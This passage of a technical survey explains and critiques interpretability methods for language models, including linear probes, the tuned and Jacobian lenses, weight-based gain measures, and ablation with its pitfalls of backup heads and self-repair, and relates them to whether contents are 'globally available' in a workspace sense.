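Hewitt and Liang found a milder case of this with probes that identified the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. An MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which extends the linear probe to pairs of words. They concluded that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. But the MLP probe's selectivity was only 1.9. In general, a more powerful probe can find more information, but its success is weaker evidence about the network.

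A probe can also fail because the researcher applies it at the wrong site or trains it on too few examples. In Hewitt and Liang's study, accuracy on grammatical dependencies dropped considerably when they trained on a small fraction of their 39,832 sentences. A convincing claim that some content is absent requires testing several kinds of probe at many sites, along with evidence that the same procedure finds contents known to be there.

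### Reading states through the model's own vocabulary

Probes find only the properties that a researcher thought to label. An alternative is to use the model's unembedding, which already converts vectors into scores for words. Let h_ℓ be the residual stream after layer ℓ, W_U the unembedding matrix and "norm" the normalisation that precedes it. The model's final scores are

W_U norm(h_ℓ + whatever the later layers add).

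The *logit lens*, which dates from 2020, leaves out the later layers:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ).

The result is the prediction that the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. This works reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that it is unreliable for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often just the word the model had read last. They identified two causes. The later layers add a vector that is not zero on average, so leaving it out distorts the result, and the same content may have different directions in different layers. They therefore fitted a correction for each layer:

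tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. It uses no human labels, so it does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the lens reads. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output and erased each one from the model's states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. This makes it unlikely that the tuned lens depends on unread information like z. However, the test measured only the effect on next-word predictions, so it could not show how many consumers use a direction.

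Training a lens on the final prediction can make it miss intermediate steps. To complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model may well compute 21 and then 42 before reaching 49, but training rewards the lens for predicting 49, not for displaying 21. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps.

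### The Jacobian lens

Their alternative, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, uses derivatives instead of fitting a prediction. Suppose someone nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer states at position t and all later positions. For a small nudge, these shifts are proportional to its size, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The researchers averaged this matrix over the starting position t, all positions t′ from t onwards and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

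J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t.

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the unembedding as usual:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector, that corresponds to one token. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers.

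Averaging is meant to separate what a state could lead the model to output from what it leads the model to output in one particular context. For example, a nudge along a direction that carries "Spanish" might raise the scores of four words by the following invented amounts.

| Question in the prompt | "Spanish" | "Hola" | "Madrid" | "peseta" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the word for "hello"? | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
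| What is the capital? | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| What was the old currency? | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each context, the direction most affects the answer to the question, but on average it most affects "Spanish", the word the model could produce if asked for it. Averaging can also hide effects. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the lens will show no connection between the direction and the word, even though the direction changes the score in every context.

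Derivatives describe cause and effect, so the J-lens gives better reason than a probe does to think that the directions it picks out influence the model. But the derivatives come from a fixed set of other prompts. A researcher who applies the lens to a new state multiplies that state by a matrix, just as with a probe, and learns nothing about what the later layers will do with it. In the experiments with Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whether or not the task turned out to depend on it. The lens also selects directions by their effect on the model's words, and critics have argued that this builds reportability into the measurement.

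### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap and the same state can be written as many different combinations of them. Suppose a state has two dimensions and the vectors are (1, 0) for "Spain", (0, 1) for "language" and (1, 1) for "Spanish". The state (3, 3) is three times "Spain" plus three times "language", and also three times "Spanish". With enough vectors, every possible state is some combination of them, so it would be uninformative to say that a state consists of J-lens vectors.

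The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts. For a chosen number k, the *J-space* is the set of all points

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0,

where v₁ to vₖ are any k of the J-lens vectors. To decompose a state h, an algorithm called gradient pursuit looks for the point in this set that is closest to h. That point is the state's J-space component, the amounts aᵢ show how strongly each word is present, and the rest of h is the non-J-space component. With k = 1, the state (3, 3) becomes three times "Spanish", with nothing left over.

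The division depends on k. With k = 1, the closest point to the state (3, 1) is three times "Spain". The remainder, (0, 1), is the vector for "language", but it counts as outside the J-space. With k = 2, it would count as inside. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary and usually set it to at most 25. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, after roughly 25 vectors, adding another improves the approximation no more than adding a random direction would. The J-space component typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the residual stream activations.

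A lens that can name only single tokens will miss some contents or split them up. "Prompt injection", a term for malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and someone has to notice that they belong together. More abstract contents may have no suitable word at all. The researchers describe extensions to longer phrases but think these can be improved. A list of words also does not show how its items relate. If "Spain", "Portugal" and "larger" all appear, the readout does not show which country the model represents as larger. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly uninterpretable, and the researchers do not know whether those layers lack such contents or the lens fails to detect them. A word's absence from a readout is therefore as hard to interpret as a probe's failure.

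### Looking for a workspace with probes alone

Some researchers have used decoding to look for signs of a workspace directly. In the version of global workspace theory that Dehaene and others developed for the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace by *ignition*. A weak stimulus fades, but once it passes a threshold, activity suddenly increases and the content becomes available everywhere. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for similar jumps in 12 models. He trained a linear probe at every layer on tasks such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies:

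accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

Here y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest accuracy, ℓ₀ is the layer at which the curve is halfway up, and β is its steepness, which Rahbar calls the Ignition Index. β averaged 130.0 in standard transformers and 68.7 in Mamba models, which have no attention. When he shuffled the labels, the average over the models he tested fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the steep curves depend on real properties of the text. He had also predicted that β would rise with model size and with the clarity of the input, which he varied by masking some words, but neither prediction held.

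Rahbar's estimates of the slope β should be treated with caution. In 23% of the fits, β reached the maximum he allowed, 300, although the difference between transformers and Mamba remained when he excluded these fits. In his formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% of its range over 4.39/β layers, or about 0.03 layers for β = 130 and 0.06 for β = 68.7. Probes placed a whole layer apart can hardly distinguish these slopes. Even if depth is scaled from 0 to 1, as on his graphs, the rise for β = 130 takes less than one layer in a 24-layer model.

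Even a perfect measurement of steepness would not establish availability. If one layer of a network wrote z into the state and no later component used it, probe accuracy would jump from chance to 100% in a single layer. The Ignition Index would be extremely high, but the breadth would be zero. Rahbar also probed only the last token, so a jump might mark the layer at which an attention head moves the content to that position. His results support the claim that certain grammatical properties become linearly decodable more abruptly in transformers than in Mamba. He notes that linear probes do not show what a model causally computes, and he leaves to future work a test by amnesic probing, which removes the decoded information.

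The brain experiments behind the idea of ignition varied the strength of a stimulus. Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment on Claude by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and inserting the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …". At each layer, they measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states produced by the two unmixed names. In the early layers, the state moved gradually as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. This is better evidence of an all-or-none transition than a steep accuracy curve, but the experiment also describes the state without testing which later computations depend on it.

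### From a readout to an intervention

Decoding gives a causal experiment a candidate direction and a set of layers and positions to try, but a probe's weights are not always the right direction to edit. Suppose that the language of the text, s, is 1 for Spanish and 0 for French and shifts the state along (1, 0), while the formality of the text, f, shifts it along (1, 1). The state is then (s + f, f). The ideal probe for s has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly s. To turn French into Spanish by moving the state along these weights, an experimenter has to add (0.5, −0.5), which raises s by 1 but also lowers f by 0.5. Adding (1, 0) would change only the language. The experimenter can find that direction by subtracting the average French state from the average Spanish one, provided that the two sets of passages are equally formal.

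Readouts can also predict where an intervention should work. On the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching first place in that order as Claude Opus 4.5 processed the last position. The number 42 did so about 8% of the model's depth after 21, and 49 only in the final layers. If these readouts reflect the computation, replacing an intermediate result at the depths where it appears in the lens should change the answer. In a test with activation patching, the depths that mattered were the ones the lens had indicated.

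## Architecture and weights: which components are able to read a content

Probes and lenses examine the states that a network produces. Researchers can also study the network's architecture, which determines where a state can go, and its weights, which determine how strongly each component responds to it.

### The argument from the shared stream

A short argument seems to show from the architecture alone that everything in a transformer's residual stream is globally available:

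1. Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream.
2. Every component in a later layer takes the stream as its input, either at the same position or, through attention, from an earlier one.
3. A component that takes a vector as input is able to use every content in it.
4. Therefore, every content in the stream is available to all later components.

Ordinary descriptions of transformers come close to attributing global availability to the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) calls the stream a shared communication channel. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads as compressing information into parts of the stream that are "globally available for downstream layers to read from", though only within one forward pass.

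The first two premises are true of a standard transformer, but a component can receive a vector without reading a given direction in it. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and an attention head has 64. To compute what it copies from a position, the head multiplies the stream by a matrix with 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Any matrix of that shape sends at least 4,032 independent directions to zero. If it sends the direction for "Spanish" to zero, the head copies the same thing whether or not the text is in Spanish, apart from a slight effect of the normalisation step. The direction could still affect where the head attends, which depends on two other matrices of the same size.

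An MLP block usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so almost every direction affects at least one of its neurons. But a neuron with input weights w responds to a direction v in proportion to w · v, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. Nearly every neuron therefore reacts very slightly to nearly every content. Counting such reactions as use would make the third premise true, but nearly every content would then qualify as "available", and the term would distinguish almost nothing.

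The conclusion is also too broad. If every content in the stream is globally available, then so are the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and any property that no later component needs. Theories of consciousness use global availability to distinguish some contents from others, which a test that every content passes cannot do.

Language agents, programs built around a language model, raise the same problem. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character's perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans go into a single text file, which the character draws on for later decisions. This looks like a workspace, but nothing has to compete for entry because everything gets in. They therefore propose adding a function that periodically selects, say, 50 items as candidates for a central workspace.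 They don't think the workspace has to be small, because in their view a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious.

### Rating the architecture against a checklist

Butlin and colleagues (2023) had already considered whether the residual stream could be a global workspace. They turned global workspace theory's four conditions for a workspace into indicators of consciousness in AI. These conditions include a limited-capacity bottleneck and global broadcast. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a later article on the method, explains that such indicators can inform estimates of how likely a particular system is to be conscious.

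The broadcast indicator requires all modules to take the workspace's contents as input. Butlin and colleagues noted two points in favour of the residual stream. Later attention heads can use whatever a layer writes to it, and it has fewer dimensions than the layers that read from it and write to it, which might make it a bottleneck. But the stream is as wide as the input to the whole system, so it may not be a bottleneck.

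They considered the lack of recurrence a more basic problem. If each module belongs to a single layer, a content written at layer 20 never reaches the modules in layers 1 to 19, so the broadcast is not global. If a module instead extends over many layers, the stream connecting those layers is part of the module, and there is no separate workspace. They concluded that the case for any of the four indicators in transformers was relatively weak.

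This objection is stronger against a workspace than against availability, because a content that many later components can use is available to many consumers even if earlier layers never receive it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also relax the broadcast condition from all modules to "sufficiently many", though they don't specify how many that is. They argue that a conscious system would not lose consciousness if it gained one more module that could send information to the workspace but not receive any.

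*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, preprint, January 2026) gives the most explicit rating of language models. It defines six markers of a workspace, the first of which is global availability. A system has this marker if it contains a state that several processes can write to, that several can read in a way that affects what they do next, and that supports at least two distinct functions, such as planning and reporting. One check is whether disrupting the state disrupts several functions.

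Tait and colleagues rate global availability as "Partial", with low confidence, for GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek without added tools. They give all four models the same rating because they assume each is a standard transformer, in some cases with expert sub-networks, and propose the residual stream as the shared state. This is a more cautious version of the earlier argument from the shared stream.

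Even "Partial" seems generous by their own definition, which requires reliable indicators across a family of tasks and control of at least one major confound. They cite no task results for the base models. They explain that researchers lack access to the models' internal mechanisms, but DeepSeek has published V3's weights, so the experiments were possible on that model.

Tait and colleagues also rated five designs that combine language models with an explicit shared store, and gave all five "Strong" for global availability. They warn that the designers set out to match the theory. A built-in channel also may not be used. He and Wu found that one trained network with a workspace made almost no use of its broadcast.

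Later work focuses on part of the stream rather than the whole. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that the case for the whole stream is weak, but adds that the J-space seems to act as a bottleneck. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) regards this as a partial answer to the architectural worry, because it concerns a single forward pass, in which depth replaces recurrence.

### How strongly an MLP block responds

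If some contents are more widely available than others, the weights might treat their directions differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several tests of this. For a direction v of length 1 at layer ℓ, the researchers feed v by itself into the MLP block of the next layer and measure the length of the output. They then divide by the median length for random directions u:

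MLP gain(v) = ‖MLP_ℓ₊₁(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP_ℓ₊₁(u)‖.

A gain of 1 means the block responds to v no more strongly than to a typical random direction. The researchers compared 2,000 J-lens vectors at each layer with the output directions of 2,000 single neurons in the preceding MLP block.

The median gain of the J-lens vectors was about 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the output. The gain of the neurons' output directions stayed near 1 throughout. The model writes along these directions, so not every direction it uses has the high gain of the J-lens vectors. This comparison is rather weak, though, because a single neuron's output may be only a fragment of a content.

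The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature*, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. To see how closely a feature aligns with the J-space, the researchers applied the J-lens to its direction, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and calculated the excess kurtosis of the scores:

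κ = average of ((s − m) / σ)⁴ − 3,

where s is a word's score, m is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. Scores that follow a bell curve have a κ of 0. If a few words score far above all the others, κ is high.

A feature for numerical limits and ranges had a κ of 20.9, and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the first digit of a page range had a κ of only 0.5, and its top words had no apparent connection with page numbers.

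The researchers sorted the features by κ and drew 2,000 from each of six bands. The top 1% had the highest gain, while the bottom half stayed near 1. In the early middle layers, the top features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens, which is limited to single tokens, captures the model's workspace imperfectly. However, κ is also high for features that only promote a particular next word, so sorting by it does not isolate contents that serve many purposes.

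Some of the difference probably arises because the J-lens is built from the effects of small nudges. The nudges reach the output partly through the next MLP block, so the method favours directions to which that block is sensitive. This does not guarantee a high gain, since the same method produces vectors with a gain near 1 in the early layers.

### What a high gain leaves open

Gain measures the length of the block's output, not its direction. A block that responded to "Spanish" and "French" with the same long vector would have a high gain for both, even though its output would not distinguish them. A block that erased "Spanish" from the stream by adding a large negative amount of it would also have a high gain.

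The measurement also presents each direction alone, whereas the stream normally contains many contents at once. The researchers acknowledge that the gain may depend on this context and call their measure a first approximation. Two simplified neurons show how much the context could matter. Suppose that, for an input x, the first outputs max(0, w · x − 1) and the second outputs max(0, w · x), and that the direction for "Spanish" adds 1 to w · x in each.

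| Neuron | "Spanish" alone | Other contents alone | Other contents plus "Spanish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, where other contents contribute 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second, where other contents contribute −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Spanish" has no effect on the first neuron by itself, but it doubles that neuron's output when the other contents are present. The second neuron responds to "Spanish" only when it is presented alone. A test of isolated directions would therefore miss the first neuron and wrongly count the second as able to read "Spanish" in context.

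A high gain might also come from one very sensitive neuron, which would be poor evidence of wide availability. To examine this, the researchers took the same six bands of features and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If neurons had no preference, each band would contain the best match for about 17% of them. At the peak, in the early part of the middle layers, the top band contained the best match for 42% of neurons and the bottom band for 6%. For output weights, the preference for the top bands was greatest in later layers. This would fit with many neurons reading from the J-space soon after it forms and many writing to it as the model prepares its output.

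The researchers call this measure breadth, but it counts matches between weights, pooled across 2,000 features, rather than the share of consumers that respond correctly to a changed content. In a block with 20,000 neurons, 42% would be 8,400 neurons, or about four per feature. Each neuron may also respond to features other than its best match, so the true number of readers per feature could be much higher, but the 42% figure does not show that any one content has many readers.

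### Heads that carry J-space content between positions

A content can reach consumers at other positions only through attention heads. A head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ to the stream, where the matrix M determines what the head copies. M combines the head's value matrix, which reads from the stream, with its output matrix, which writes to the stream. The researchers gave each head two scores for how well its M carries a set of directions.

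The first is the head's gain, the average length of Mv over the directions v in the set, relative to the same average for random directions. The second is *label preservation*, or whether the head keeps the directions distinct. For each direction, this measure ranks all the directions in the set by how closely they match the head's output. A direction scores 1 if it comes first in its own ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. In this invented example, a head keeps "German" intact but mixes up the other two languages.

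| Direction the head receives | Cosine of output with "Spanish" | With "French" | With "German" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spanish" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| "French" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| "German" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The average is 2/3. A head that copied its whole input unchanged would average 1, but it would also average 1 on random directions. The researchers therefore compared each head's average with its result on random directions, so that indiscriminate copying scores zero.

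They then ranked all the heads in the middle layers on gain and on label preservation, took the worse of each head's two ranks, and called the best 1% the *broadcast heads* for that set of directions. Some heads will always be in the top 1%, so finding broadcast heads is informative only when the best heads for J-lens vectors are compared with the best heads for other sets of directions.

One of these other sets consisted of the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. The broadcast heads for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those for the rotated vectors, the neurons' output directions or any of three groups of autoencoder features. Because the rotated vectors scored lower, the way the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another can't be the only reason heads carry them easily. Among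 the autoencoder features, the group with the highest κ did best.

This is stronger evidence about content than MLP gain, because label preservation requires a head to keep "Spanish" distinct from "French". But it describes only M. The weights Aᵢⱼ depend on the input, and a head that gives almost no weight to the position holding "Spanish" delivers almost none of that content, however well M preserves it. Even if the content is delivered, a consumer at the new position still has to read it. The researchers also switched the broadcast heads off during runs, which impaired the model's reports of concepts they had injected.

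Measuring weights alone cannot explain why a model uses a content for one task but not another, because the weights are the same in both. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space, the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The J-lens vector for "Spanish" has the same gain and the same broadcast heads available to carry it in both tasks.

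## Ablation: what stops working when a content is removed

Unlike a probe or a measurement of weights, ablation can test whether a network uses a content. If an experimenter removes "Spanish" from the residual stream and the model can no longer name the language of a passage, the task probably depended on that content. If the model still answers correctly, the task may not have depended on it. Either conclusion can be wrong, partly because ablation always replaces the content with something else.

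### Choosing what to put in its place

Later components always receive some vector, so an experimenter who removes a component's output has to replace it. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over many inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output on another randomly chosen input. The replacement is supposed to contain no information about the content, but with all three methods it often does.

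Suppose a model is processing a Spanish passage. One of its neurons outputs 5 for Spanish passages and 3 for French ones, and a later component treats values above 4 as Spanish and those below 4 as French.

| Ablation | New value | What the later component receives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A signal for French, four times the normal strength |
| Mean, half the inputs Spanish | 4 | No signal either way |
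| Mean, 90% of the inputs Spanish | 4.8 | A signal for Spanish, at 80% of the normal strength |
| Resample, from a Spanish passage | 5 | The normal signal for Spanish |
| Resample, from a French passage | 3 | The normal signal for French |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on a single scale. For two prompts that differ only in the content of interest, they define the dose of a replacement value v as

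λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's two normal values and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. In the example, zero ablation has a dose of −4. Experimenters who use the standard methods do not choose the dose, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

To remove a direction v of length 1 from a state h, the experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

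h′ = h − (h · v)v.

This works well if all of the content lies along v and little else does. A probe's weights often don't give such a direction. In the earlier example of a state (s + f, f), where s is the language and f the formality of the text, the ideal probe for s had weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves (f + s/2, f + s/2). The old probe is now useless, but if s and f are independent and each is 0 or 1 half the time, a new probe can still get the language right in 75% of cases. Projecting out the new probe's direction as well leaves (0, 0), which removes the formality too. Projecting out (1, 0) instead would have left (0, f), which removes the language and keeps the formality.

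*Iterative nullspace projection* automates the first approach. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, trains another on what is left, and continues until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this procedure to test whether BERT uses the properties that probes can decode from it. They removed one property at a time from the vectors that BERT's last layer produces, then had BERT predict the word at each position. The word was visible in the input, so BERT was right about 94% of the time before anything was removed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

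| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
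| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Probes could identify where phrases begin and end, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation. Their probe accuracies are also hard to compare, since always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% for dependencies. The two phrase properties still show that a probe can succeed on information that the next stage does not need.

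Most of the collapse in the first row did not depend on which directions were removed, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors already lowered accuracy to 12.31%. The evidence for the 12 parts of speech is much better, because random removal lowered accuracy by under five points, compared with 32 for targeted removal. In a second control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. Accuracy returned to roughly normal or better for every property except dependency, where it reached only 73.78%, evidently because removing dependency information had also removed other information.

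Removing a content can also affect some words much more than others, which an average doesn't show. In a version of the test that hid the word to be predicted, removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

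The main experiment had only one task and one consumer, the output stage after the last layer. A property that this stage ignores may still matter to earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase starts from earlier layers of the hidden-word version, predictions did get somewhat worse, especially when the removal was at layer 5 or 7. They also found that removed information could come back. In the version with the word visible, they removed information about the 12 parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, and probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may have rebuilt the property from non-linear traces.

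### How a backup hides use

Suppose components A and B each write 1 if a passage is in Spanish and 0 otherwise. A third component, which identifies the language, outputs "Spanish" if it receives a 1 from either.

| Removed | From A | From B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Spanish |
| A | 0 | 1 | Spanish |
| B | 1 | 0 | Spanish |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

If two components carry copies of the same content, an experimenter who removes one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient alone, and describes it as a major reason causal experiments on networks can support incompatible explanations. Testing every pair of components would solve the problem for two copies, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and a content with three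 copies would survive the removal of any two.

In a well-studied case, GPT-2 small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

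If a backup component does nothing until the main components fail, tests on the intact network cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing an attention head grows once the main heads have been removed. Ranking heads by this growth identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking that used only the intact network. The method finds backups only for a set of components the experimenter already suspects are important.

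### Self-repair and its causes

Larger models compensate too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla while it completed factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred word with the drop in that score when they replaced the layer's output. After they removed attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which usually lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. When they removed a layer in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

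Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency when they removed single heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied greatly from word to word. It was almost absent for some words, while for others the correct word's score rose after they removed a head that had supported it.

They traced perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5 directly. If removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

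Ahmad and colleagues offer another explanation that involves no backup. Suppose one neuron raises the score of "True" by 10, and a second neuron responds by lowering it by 3. If an experimenter removes the first, the second stops lowering the score, so the score falls by only 7. Someone who expected a loss of 10 might report that the network repaired 30% of the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call the second neuron a counterweight. A backup should stay inactive until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change in proportion to the dose. In four models that judged whether statements were true, they found such proportional changes in 68 of 81 candidate directions, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. This is one narrow task, and they had selected the directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood.

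Opposition of this kind seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during normal runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. This limits availability, because if the next layer erases a content, only that layer can read it at that position. Removing a layer also removes the next layer's correction, so the loss understates what the removed layer contributed.

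The two explanations are compatible. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads are removed from Pythia-410M one after another, backup heads contribute more and other heads gradually stop suppressing the copied word. In GPT-2 small, it is unclear whether one or both explanations apply. Gong and colleagues showed that the backups cause the repair, since holding them at their original outputs after removing the main heads sharply reduced the margin. But holding a counterweight at its original output would also reduce the margin, and Ahmad and colleagues found that all seven heads that followed their law in this circuit were counterweights.

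This difference matters for availability because a backup gives the content a second route to a consumer, while a counterweight or a change in normalisation only makes the first route look less important. McGrath and colleagues also point out that their measurements concern the score of one word. Later layers may restore that score without restoring the features the missing layer would have supplied to other components, so a model might complete the current sentence correctly and still have lost the content for every other purpose.

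### How damage can imitate use

The opposite error occurs when an ablation breaks a computation that doesn't depend on the content. Suppose the residual stream's projection onto some direction is 11 for Spanish passages and 9 for French ones. Another component detects whether the passage is about football, and it works properly when this value is between about 9 and 11. Projecting out the direction sets the value to 0, which removes the difference between the languages but also the baseline of 10 that they share. The component fails, and the experimenter may conclude that recognising football depends on the language. Setting the value to 10 instead of 0 would have avoided the mistake.

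Random controls help to detect such damage, but they should match the real ablation in the size of the change as well as the number of directions removed. Ten random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions contain on average only 10/4,096, or about 0.2%, of a vector's squared length. If the ten directions under test contain 5%, removing the random ones changes the state far less and may look harmless for that reason alone.

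In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three main heads in depth, in the damage they did, and in how much they changed the model's output. Removing these sets identified the backups with an AUROC of only 0.40, no better than chance. The backups' response therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much the network was disturbed.

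*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found regions that appeared to respond to emotions.

### Removing the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the broadest ablation of verbalisable contents so far. At each position in each of a range of middle layers, the researchers projected out the ten most active J-lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They spared the vectors for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs in a normal run, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges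 of layers.

Heavy ablation reduced the model's accuracy on two-hop questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less. Many of those that did change depended on an unstated inference about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model's text was still fluent, but its continuations were more generic.

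The researchers then tested fourteen tasks, counting mathematics with and without written steps separately.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammaticality |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop reasoning, trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a Caesar cipher |
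| Much smaller loss with written steps than without | School mathematics problems |

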